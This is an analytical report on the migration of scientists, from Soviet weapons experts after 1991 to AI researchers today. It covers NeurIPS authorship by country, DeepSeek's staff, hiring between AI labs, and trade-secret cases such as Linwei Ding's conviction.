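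Most scientists who left the laboratories stayed in Russia and became traders, drivers or repairmen, and most who emigrated went to the West or Israel. The Kharkov Institute of Physics and Technology in Ukraine shrank from about 6,500 employees to 2,500. Its officials told GAO that many young specialists had gone to countries such as Germany, Canada and Brazil, but that they knew of nobody who had gone to a country of concern. Brain drain badly damaged former Soviet science, but most of the scientists who left did not go to the countries that Western governments had worried about.

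The redirection programmes started too late to explain why so few scientists left in the first years. The State Department's projects employed only 114 senior scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995, compared with 6,824 in 1999. If poverty alone had been enough to send weapons scientists to Iran, we would expect many to have gone before the money arrived. Schweitzer thinks that loyalty to Russia and to their institutes held most of them back. The security services also played a part. The programmes may have mattered more later. Schweitzer reports that nearly everyone at first expected the crisis to last only a few years, but that by 1999 despair was turning into desperation.

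Much knowledge may also have got out even though few cases are known. Scientists can give advice without emigrating, and Schweitzer thought the most likely route was a short trip abroad with official approval. In 1996 about 4,000 Russian researchers were working abroad temporarily, and he guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. Paying individual scientists also could not stop the transfers that Russia's government approved, including the training of Iranian engineers at its reactor sites.

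### Did grants keep scientists in science?

The strongest evidence on the effects of grants comes from a private programme. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros began giving $500 each to scientists in the former Soviet Union. This was about a year's salary, and some scientists were living on $7 a month. To pay quickly, the foundation automatically gave the money to applicants who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions.

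The rule made it possible to measure the grants' effect, because a scientist with three papers is probably much like one with two. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted. This comparison is better evidence than the impression of Schweitzer, who doubted that grants decided whether most researchers stayed in science. The grants went to more than 28,000 scientists and cost about $14 million, less than a twentieth of what the two science centres had spent on projects by March 2001.

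The effect on emigration was less clear. Ganguli's 2011 working paper, an earlier version of the study, found that the $500 grants reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. The best applicants also received $1,000 for their research teams, which seems to have made it easier for them to emigrate, probably because it kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad.

These results apply only partly to redirection. Soros's grants went to basic researchers, many of them in the Academy of Sciences, rather than to bomb designers. The scientists who emigrated mostly went to Western universities. The study makes it plausible that a modest payment could keep a weapons scientist at work in Russia, but it can't be used to estimate how many would otherwise have gone to Iran.

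### Who received the money

American auditors repeatedly criticised the programmes. In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that 63 percent of the spending on Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had stayed in the United States, mostly benefiting the Energy Department's laboratories, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. GAO also reported that some of the scientists were still assisting weapons programmes. Congress then limited the laboratories' share to 35 percent.

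GAO's 2001 report on the science centres was less critical. It found that they were following their own rules for checking projects, and the worst violation the Ukrainian centre had uncovered was a scientist claiming pay for time he spent in hospital. But in 2000 three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or less, and nobody monitored what they did for the rest of the year. The agreements did not forbid them from continuing nuclear weapons research for Russia. The State Department could not verify the scientists' backgrounds or reach scientists at institutes that did not apply, including four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry.

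The State Department replied that tracking scientists outside the projects would be impractical, and that it kept in touch with many of them in other ways. It also said that anecdotal evidence suggested the donors had reached about half of all senior weapons scientists. Part-time work could still help, because a scientist with a decent income from a few months' work has less need to sell secrets during the rest of the year. But because the work was part-time, the number of people "engaged" is a poor measure of how far they had moved away from weapons.

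The 2007 report was much harsher. The Energy Department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians through Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. GAO examined payment records for 6,453 of them and found that 54 percent had not claimed any weapons experience. One project planned for 27 people ended up paying 152. The department also said it had helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs, but nearly a third of these were part-time. One institute credited with 350 jobs could account for no more than 160.

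The Energy Department disputed much of this. It said asking people about their weapons work was an unreliable way to identify who had done it, and that its own records for all projects showed most participants had such experience. It also said it had since confirmed the job figures for the institute in question. GAO replied that the department had not shared that evidence, and doubted there had been time to analyse every project. GAO had chosen its projects by judgement rather than at random, so its 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole programme. Some participants may also have hidden their weapons work, since Russian officials disliked the question.

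The participants' ages are harder to justify. Fifteen percent were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union collapsed. The department answered that no rule excluded younger scientists and that projects sometimes needed them to attract older ones. Officials at Livermore added that weapons skills pass from one generation to the next, which fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi found about how designers learn. But this argument can also count against the programme, because officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said the money helped them recruit and keep young staff, some of whom might otherwise have moved to the West. At institutes that still did weapons work, American money may have helped to train the next generation of Russian weapons scientists.

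### Why Russia left

By 2007 a senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency was telling GAO that the commercial programme was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists posed no risk. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the ISTC without giving a reason. Sergei Kislyak, the ambassador who had negotiated the centre's creation, said that "the mission has been accomplished", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*.

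Russia had other motives too. Its security services had long worried that the centre gave foreigners access to military and commercial secrets, and officials disliked its tax exemption. Schweitzer thinks the lack of a champion in the government probably mattered most. The atomic ministry that had looked after the ISTC had become Rosatom, a state corporation more interested in selling reactors abroad.

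American experts disagreed about what the money had achieved. Matthew Bunn of Harvard University called the programme a "lifeline" in the 1990s for people who might have become desperate enough to sell their services. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the programme did. In 2008, Congress discovered that some of the institutes receiving American aid were working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Bunn's case is strongest for the late 1990s, when pay was still very low and the centres were reaching thousands of people. Sokolski's objection became stronger as Russia recovered and could pay its own scientists.

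The ISTC closed its Moscow office in 2015 and moved its secretariat to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The ISTC still funds civilian research by former weapons scientists, and other scientists can take part. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* lists branch offices in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The Ukrainian centre, which Russia never joined, stayed in Kyiv.

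## Where AI researchers train, work and return

In the 1990s Western governments could only guess how many Soviet weapons scientists were leaving and where they were going. AI researchers are much easier to follow because most have published papers that name their employer. The best-known studies trace researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference. They treat the country where a researcher earned a first degree as the country of origin, so a Chinese-origin researcher is someone with a first degree from a university in China.

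At first these studies suggested that China had a serious brain drain. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, the number of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China grew nearly tenfold in the decade before 2019. But many of them had gone abroad. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 conference, 56 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers were studying or working at American institutions and only 37 percent at Chinese ones.

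### China's growing share of NeurIPS authors

By 2025 most Chinese-origin researchers were staying in China. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The table compares their results with those of earlier studies.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
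|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | about 18% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who were in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figure for American first degrees comes from OODA Loop. The ranges for that year reflect slight differences between Sheehan and Zhuang's numbers and Ma and Yang's, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

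China's share of working researchers nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. The share of authors with first degrees from China almost doubled, and so did the proportion of that group who were in China. Ma and Yang think more of them stayed because China's AI industry was booming and American visa rules had tightened.

The United States has lost less than the table suggests. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Chinese-origin researchers made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, and Ma and Yang found that the share had risen by four points by 2025. Multiplying the 2025 share by the American share of all authors puts Chinese-origin researchers in the United States at about 14 percent of all authors at NeurIPS 2025, compared with about 16 percent in 2019. Their number has almost certainly risen, because the conference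 has grown so much. China's gain seems to have come mainly from new researchers who never left China, rather than from researchers leaving American laboratories.

Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures closely match the number of sampled authors who worked in each country minus the number who took a first degree there. For the United States, 34 percent minus 13 percent of a sample of just over 10,000 is a little over 2,100. The figures are therefore totals from many years of migration, not annual flows, and can't show whether migration is speeding up.

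By this count, China still has a brain drain. For every American-origin researcher in China, there were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. But China now produces so many researchers that it can lose many and still have more at home than any other country.

The Economist's separate analysis of NeurIPS 2025 gives similar results. It found that 51 percent of authors had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* adds that about 37 percent of the top researchers were in China.

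According to City AM's figures, about 60 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China, but nearly 70 percent were there in 2025. If almost everyone who studied at home also stayed, then roughly a quarter of the other 40 percent had come back. Return migration has grown in the natural sciences too. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 31 scientists who returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

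Sampling error is unlikely to explain the shift. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and also found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for much of the authorship. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (May 2026) reported similar results from a global AI conference, where mainland China and Hong Kong together supplied more than half the papers and the United States about 32 percent.

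Some of the AI researchers counted as having stayed in China may not have decided yet where to work. According to City AM, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30 percent in the West. A doctoral student in Beijing, for example, could still take a job in California.

### The Chinese researchers already in America

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals instead of comparing conferences. They looked up where the 2019 sample's 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions were working in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is so small, the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

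Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and the other six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping these researchers was "honestly quite surprising". The period included the pandemic, several years of worsening relations with China and the rise of Chinese AI companies that could offer them similar work. Yet the stay rate was close to the roughly 90 percent that had long been normal for Chinese researchers with American doctorates.

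The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Some American start-ups now build products on them.

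A stay rate counts Yang as one departure out of 100, which surely understates what his return was worth to China. It is harder to say how much China would have lost if he had stayed in Pittsburgh. Yang returned to a country that already had thousands of AI researchers, whereas Qian Xuesen had returned to one with hardly any rocket engineers. Alibaba and DeepSeek have also built strong open models in China, so the country would probably have had competitive models without Yang, though it might not have had Kimi.

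### The researchers behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled American markets in January 2025. Much of the press described its staff as young and untested. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, to reconstruct the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, covers 356 authors of seven papers.

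Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 271 of these authors, and 145 of them (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. They conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave, and that China can now produce leading researchers who never come to America.

Their second conclusion is much better supported than their first. The 70.3 percent figure is not a return rate, because the study included only people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers earn American doctorates, 900 stay and 100 go home to work for companies like DeepSeek. A survey of all 1,000 would show that 90 percent had stayed. A study of the Chinese companies' papers would show that nearly all of their American-trained authors had returned, because it would leave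 out the 900 who stayed.

OpenAlex also seems to have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the DeepSeek authors' current employers. One of the nine authors who supposedly spent five years or more in the United States had been at Optica, a society for optics researchers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is listed among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and has no known career in America.

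When a catalogue merges two people's records, the combined record has more countries and more citations than either person had. This could help explain why the 80 authors with any American affiliation also seemed the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations. It also casts doubt on the finding, based on 13 authors, that a longer stay in America made no difference to whether people returned. False foreign affiliations would also make the share who never left China look too small, so the true figure may well be above 53.5 percent.

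The 197 people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper were not all researchers, as 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The update applied a stricter rule for including authors. Foreign experience may have been more common among the company's core staff, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers on record.

Even so, DeepSeek clearly departs from the pattern Carrigan found in nuclear programmes, in which scientists trained abroad and then returned. Its staff are more like Yu Min, the physicist behind China's hydrogen bomb, who trained at home. But unlike bomb designers of the 1950s, they could read the papers and run the code of leading foreign laboratories.

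Zegart and Johnston have since extended their argument from AI to all of science and engineering. In the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), they warn that America's advantages over China are narrowing rapidly. In AI, the NeurIPS data are better evidence of this than data on one company's staff.

### How many American-trained scientists leave

To estimate how many American-trained scientists leave, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, started with everyone who earned an American doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 1980 and 2019. They trained a model to match graduates with their later publications and inferred each person's country from the employers named there. About 10 percent had left the United States after five years, 20 percent after ten and 25 percent after fifteen. In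 AI, between 20 and 30 percent left within fifteen years.

A quarter of all graduates leave within fifteen years, but the rate among foreign graduates must be much higher, because more than half of the graduates are American and the departure rate rises and falls with the share who are foreign. If nearly all those who leave are foreign, close to half of foreign graduates leave within fifteen years. Chinese graduates have historically been much more likely to stay, so graduates from some other countries must leave at even higher rates.

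China has been the most common destination in Asia since the mid-2000s. About half of the 2015–2019 graduates who left within five years went to Asia, and 40 percent of those who went to eastern and southern Asia moved to China. Those who moved to China made up only about 2 percent of all graduates from those years. This is an average across all the sciences, and the share in AI could be higher.

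To see who uses the work of scientists who leave the United States, Shvadron and colleagues also counted the patents worldwide that cite their papers. American companies and universities owned about 70 percent of the patents citing papers the scientists wrote before leaving, and still owned 50 percent of those citing papers they wrote afterwards. The new host country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent.

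Shvadron and colleagues take this as evidence that training foreigners benefits the United States even when they leave. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because American patent owners also account for about 50 percent of citations to foreign science in general. By this measure, they use an emigrant's later papers about as much as any other foreign scientist's. The training may still have helped, since some of the papers might not have been written without it.

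Patents are also a poor guide to security. A company can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it, and a weapons laboratory has even less reason to patent its work. If a scientist helps a rival government do something it could not do before, that government may not care that American companies make more use of the scientist's published work.

### Why losses show up late

Sheehan and Zhuang found that nearly nine in ten researchers stayed, while Shvadron and colleagues found that a quarter left. The two results are consistent. If 87 of 100 people remain after six years, the average annual loss r solves (1 − r)⁶ = 0.87, which gives about 2.3 percent. At that rate, 29 percent would leave within fifteen years, near the top of the range that Shvadron and colleagues report for AI. The two studies cover different groups, so the close match is partly luck. DeepSeek's authors come from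 the minority who left or from the much larger group who never went.

Sheehan and Zhuang measured how well the United States kept the AI researchers it already had. The figures for new arrivals are worse. A Stanford report found that the number of AI scholars moving to the country had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the past year, according to Fortune (2026). More scholars were still arriving than leaving.

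Such a fall in arrivals can go unnoticed because the total number of researchers changes slowly. Suppose the United States has 1,000 Chinese-origin AI researchers and loses 2.3 percent of them a year. It needs 23 arrivals a year to keep the number steady. If arrivals halve to 11.5 a year, the number falls towards 500, but after ten years it is still about 896 (500 + 500 × 0.977¹⁰). The last column of the table applies the 89 percent fall to the same group.

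| Years after the change | Arrivals halve | Arrivals fall by 89 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 945 | 902 |
| 10 | 896 | 816 |
| 20 | 814 | 669 |

In the first year after arrivals halved, the country would lose only about a dozen researchers out of 1,000, far too few to show up in a sample like Sheehan and Zhuang's. A government that waited for a visible shortage before acting would be at least several years late. Rebuilding the number of researchers would also take years, because new arrivals are few compared with the people already there.

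Keeping researchers who have already come matters about as much as attracting new ones, at least over a decade. If the annual loss rose by half, to 3.45 percent, while arrivals stayed at 23 a year, there would be about 901 researchers after ten years, almost the same number as when arrivals halve.

These numbers are not a forecast, because the real group has been growing and some of its members will retire or change careers. The example also treats everyone as equally likely to leave, but in the data from Shvadron and colleagues, the annual loss falls from a little over 2 percent in the first ten years after graduation to about 1.3 percent in the next five. If new researchers stop arriving, those who remain will be older and more settled, so the stay rate may rise even as their number falls.

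### India, Europe and the rest of Asia

India sends many of its researchers abroad but has attracted much less attention. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, people with Indian first degrees made up 11 percent of researchers at American institutions, the same share as people with European first degrees. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India's share of top researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and the share of those Indian researchers working in the United States also fell. No Indian institution appeared in Carnegie's top 30 in either year. Unlike China, India does not seem able to absorb top researchers who no longer go to America.

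Europe keeps 60 percent of the researchers it educates, which is now less than China's 69 percent and far below America's 89 percent. Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work between 2022 and 2025, but ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the ranking. South Korea keeps 77 percent, more than China, so a country much smaller than China or the United States can apparently hold on to its researchers. Its science university, KAIST, rose twelve places to third, and two universities in Singapore entered the top twenty.

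### What papers, degrees and citations miss

NeurIPS papers were a better guide to the best AI research when the leading companies published most of their work. *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (Education Research Report, 2026) includes the abstract of a study that linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records. Researchers who moved into industry published less and patented more, and industry increasingly attracted younger and foreign-born people. The top 1 percent of industry scientists who still published earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. A young foreign researcher who joins a leading American company may therefore drop out of the NeurIPS data just as their work starts to matter most for security.

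Counting papers probably makes the United States look weaker than it is. Google was the top institution at NeurIPS in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. Peking University may have improved, but Google may also have published less. Chinese companies have been more willing than American ones to publish their methods, as DeepSeek's seven papers show, so a count of papers is likely to miss more of the American work than of the Chinese.

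Company staff lists give different figures. 凤凰网 cites an Economist analysis in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. It also mentions a leaked list suggesting that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. At NeurIPS 2025, the share among researchers in the United States was about 42 percent. American companies depend on Chinese researchers, but NeurIPS data can't show how much any one company does.

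First degrees can also mislead about where researchers come from. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known AI researchers in America, grew up in Sichuan, China, but took her first degree at Princeton, so these studies would count her as American. Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua, would count as Chinese. He then took a doctorate in Hong Kong and helped write one of the century's most cited papers at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, so the paper could count as either American or Chinese research. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

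The results also depend on how selective a study is. MacroPolo (2019), the research group that began the series Ma and Yang continued, found that Chinese-born researchers wrote about 25 percent of the upper-tier work at NeurIPS in 2018 but only about 9 percent of the most elite work. The second figure came from 113 authors whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation, ten of whom were Chinese. China's lead in 2025 might be much smaller, or larger, among the few hundred people who matter most to frontier AI.

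A researcher's citation count can reflect their company's fame as well as their own skill. Between the two DeepSeek studies, the median author's citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because many people cited the company's own 2025 papers.

Even basic headcounts differ. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网, while the Stanford report covered by Fortune says the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". The two must be counting different people, and including developers could make a large difference. Employment records like those in the Census study would avoid many of these problems, because they include people who never publish. But American records stop when someone takes a job in China, so they can't show what happens to researchers after they return.

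## What a researcher takes from one AI company to another

Employment records can show that a researcher changed companies, but not what the new employer learned. What it could learn depends on how companies build frontier models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from trillions of words, which can take thousands of chips and months of computing. In post-training, the company trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Researchers have to choose the data, the size of the model and many other settings. Testing a choice at full size usually takes too much computing, so they try it on small models and judge whether it will still work on a large one.

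### What moves

Many of these experiments fail, and companies seldom publish the failures. A researcher who saw them can save a new employer weeks of work and a lot of compute by saying which ideas a rival already tried and dropped. For example, Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself bring massive gains (*How useful is the information you get*). Buck works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and often talks to people inside the companies.

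Some valuable recipes are very short. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. The rule is that D should be about 20 times N. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so C was about 3.15 × 10²³. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so by this rule OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

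A recruit could have explained the Chinchilla rule to a new employer in a minute. It is explicit knowledge, and only secrecy kept it from spreading. A full training recipe is much longer because it includes the mixture of data sources and many settings, and a researcher who leaves without documents will forget some of it.

Judgement is tacit in the stricter sense. An experienced researcher has a feel for which ideas are worth a week of computing time, which small gains will vanish in a larger model, and when an odd result is just a bug. People learn this by making many such judgements alongside others who are good at them, much as bomb designers learned when to trust their computer programs.

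Researchers also bring their contacts. Buck says he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. Former colleagues are possible recruits too, so one hire can lead to several more.

Buck guesses that, overall, an insider's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. However, he was judging its value for safety research, and he considers training methods the least important part for that. A rival that wants to copy those methods might value the information more.

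### What stays behind

A researcher who leaves lawfully does not take chips, code, private data or model weights (the parameter values that training produces). A training recipe designed for 100,000 chips may be of little use to a company with 5,000. The old employer also keeps the rest of the team, which knows how the researcher's work fitted with everyone else's.

A new employer may have to wait before it can use what a recruit knows. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a company does only a few large pretraining runs a year, and improvements have to fit into one of them. Post-training is easier for smaller laboratories, though still very hard, and it can take in improvements almost continuously. We therefore expect a recruit's knowledge of post-training to help sooner than knowledge of pretraining.

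Much of what a recruit knows is already public. Buck doubts that the leading companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data. American and Chinese researchers still publish together. The research company alphaXiv found that since 2018 they have collaborated more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, and Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers.

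### The hiring contest of 2025–26

Companies have paid very large sums for researchers. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive disputed his account. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reports that all 11 of the first researchers Meta named for the laboratory were immigrants educated in other countries, and that seven were born in China.

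Some companies have hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion in a similar deal with Windsurf, which makes coding software. These sums also paid for the licences and bought out investors, so they overstate what Google paid for the staff.

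Even these sums did not keep researchers for long. In the summer of 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and reportedly returned to OpenAI.

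Researchers told Axios that they also care about access to compute, influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some think they should earn what they can before AI automates more of their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that new recruits come for the money rather than the mission. Departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people left behind, so the old employer can lose more than the new one gains.

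### From Google and OpenAI to ByteDance and Tencent

Most of these moves were between American companies. Most leading Chinese-origin researchers in America stay there, but a few senior ones have gone to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he was the lead author of a 2016 paper on the neural network behind Google Translate. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance, which owns TikTok, to lead basic research in its AI team, Seed.

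KrASIA reported that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese technology company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. He had earned his doctorate at Princeton, where he helped develop ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. In April 2025, while still at OpenAI, he published an essay arguing that choosing good problems and measuring progress on them would now matter more than inventing new training methods. Any rival could read the essay for free, but by hiring Yao, Tencent also gained someone who could apply those ideas.

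A different researcher named Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic in 2025 for Google DeepMind, an American competitor. According to Metz and Tan, he wrote that he left partly because he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's "anti-China statements". Articles sometimes confuse the two men, but only the one from OpenAI went to a Chinese company.

It is too early to say what Wu and Yao have done for their new employers. ByteDance and Tencent already had large AI teams and plenty of money, so they could use an experienced leader much better than Libya could use centrifuges. But their strength also makes it harder to separate the leader's contribution from what the team would have done anyway.

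### What the law allows

Employers in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, can do little to stop staff from joining a rival. The state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century. Its courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets courts in some other states block a move because the employee could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that a California court saw the doctrine as turning an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete clause.

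Britain allows more. Its courts can enforce a non-compete clause if it is no wider than necessary to protect the business. An employer can also put someone on "garden leave", keeping them at home on full pay until their notice period ends. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using paid non-compete clauses of six months to a year for some of its British staff. If Buck is roughly right about how quickly inside information becomes public, most of it would be useless after a year away. Unlike China, which has restricted travel for some AI staff, Britain lets these people leave the country.

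Delaying a researcher's move to another company protects a secret setting or an unreleased model until it is out of date, but the researcher's judgement stays useful for longer. Similarly, Qian Xuesen could still teach China's missile engineers after five years of detention.

Theft is a separate matter from changing jobs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages from the company's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's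 technology. His claim was never tested, because the authorities arrested him in March 2024, within a few months of his resignation.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

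Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and four entities connected with the start-up investor MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that departing xAI employees allegedly took. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. One of them, Xuechen Li, allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal account. Another allegedly copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing future plans. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because it did not allege that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or used the files. Courthouse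 News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her as writing that "mere possession of trade secrets" is not enough.

xAI tried again, adding that OpenAI had asked Li about his past work. Lin called such questions routine and dismissed the suit for good in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported an appeal in July. An earlier success had also weakened xAI's case. It had won an order that kept Li from starting at OpenAI until he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Since Li never worked there, it was hard to argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

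Apple may do better with its lawsuit against OpenAI and two former Apple employees, filed in July 2026 over trade secrets that mostly concern hardware rather than AI models. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of them is legal in California, but he thinks OpenAI has a problem if they brought documents that it is now using. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that the judge said in October he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and that OpenAI offered not to use the information while the case continues.

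Even with proof that someone took files, it is hard to prove that a model benefited from them. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case about self-driving cars in which an expert said that a rival could not have developed its system independently in the ten weeks it had taken. This was enough for an early order against the rival. But in frontier AI, every company improves quickly, so a sudden advance is much weaker evidence of theft.

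### Whether job moves narrow the gap

The effect of lawful moves is also hard to measure, but research on other industries suggests that firms learn by hiring. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that companies gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from knowledgeable employers, and that restrictions on job moves affect how much companies learn from outside.

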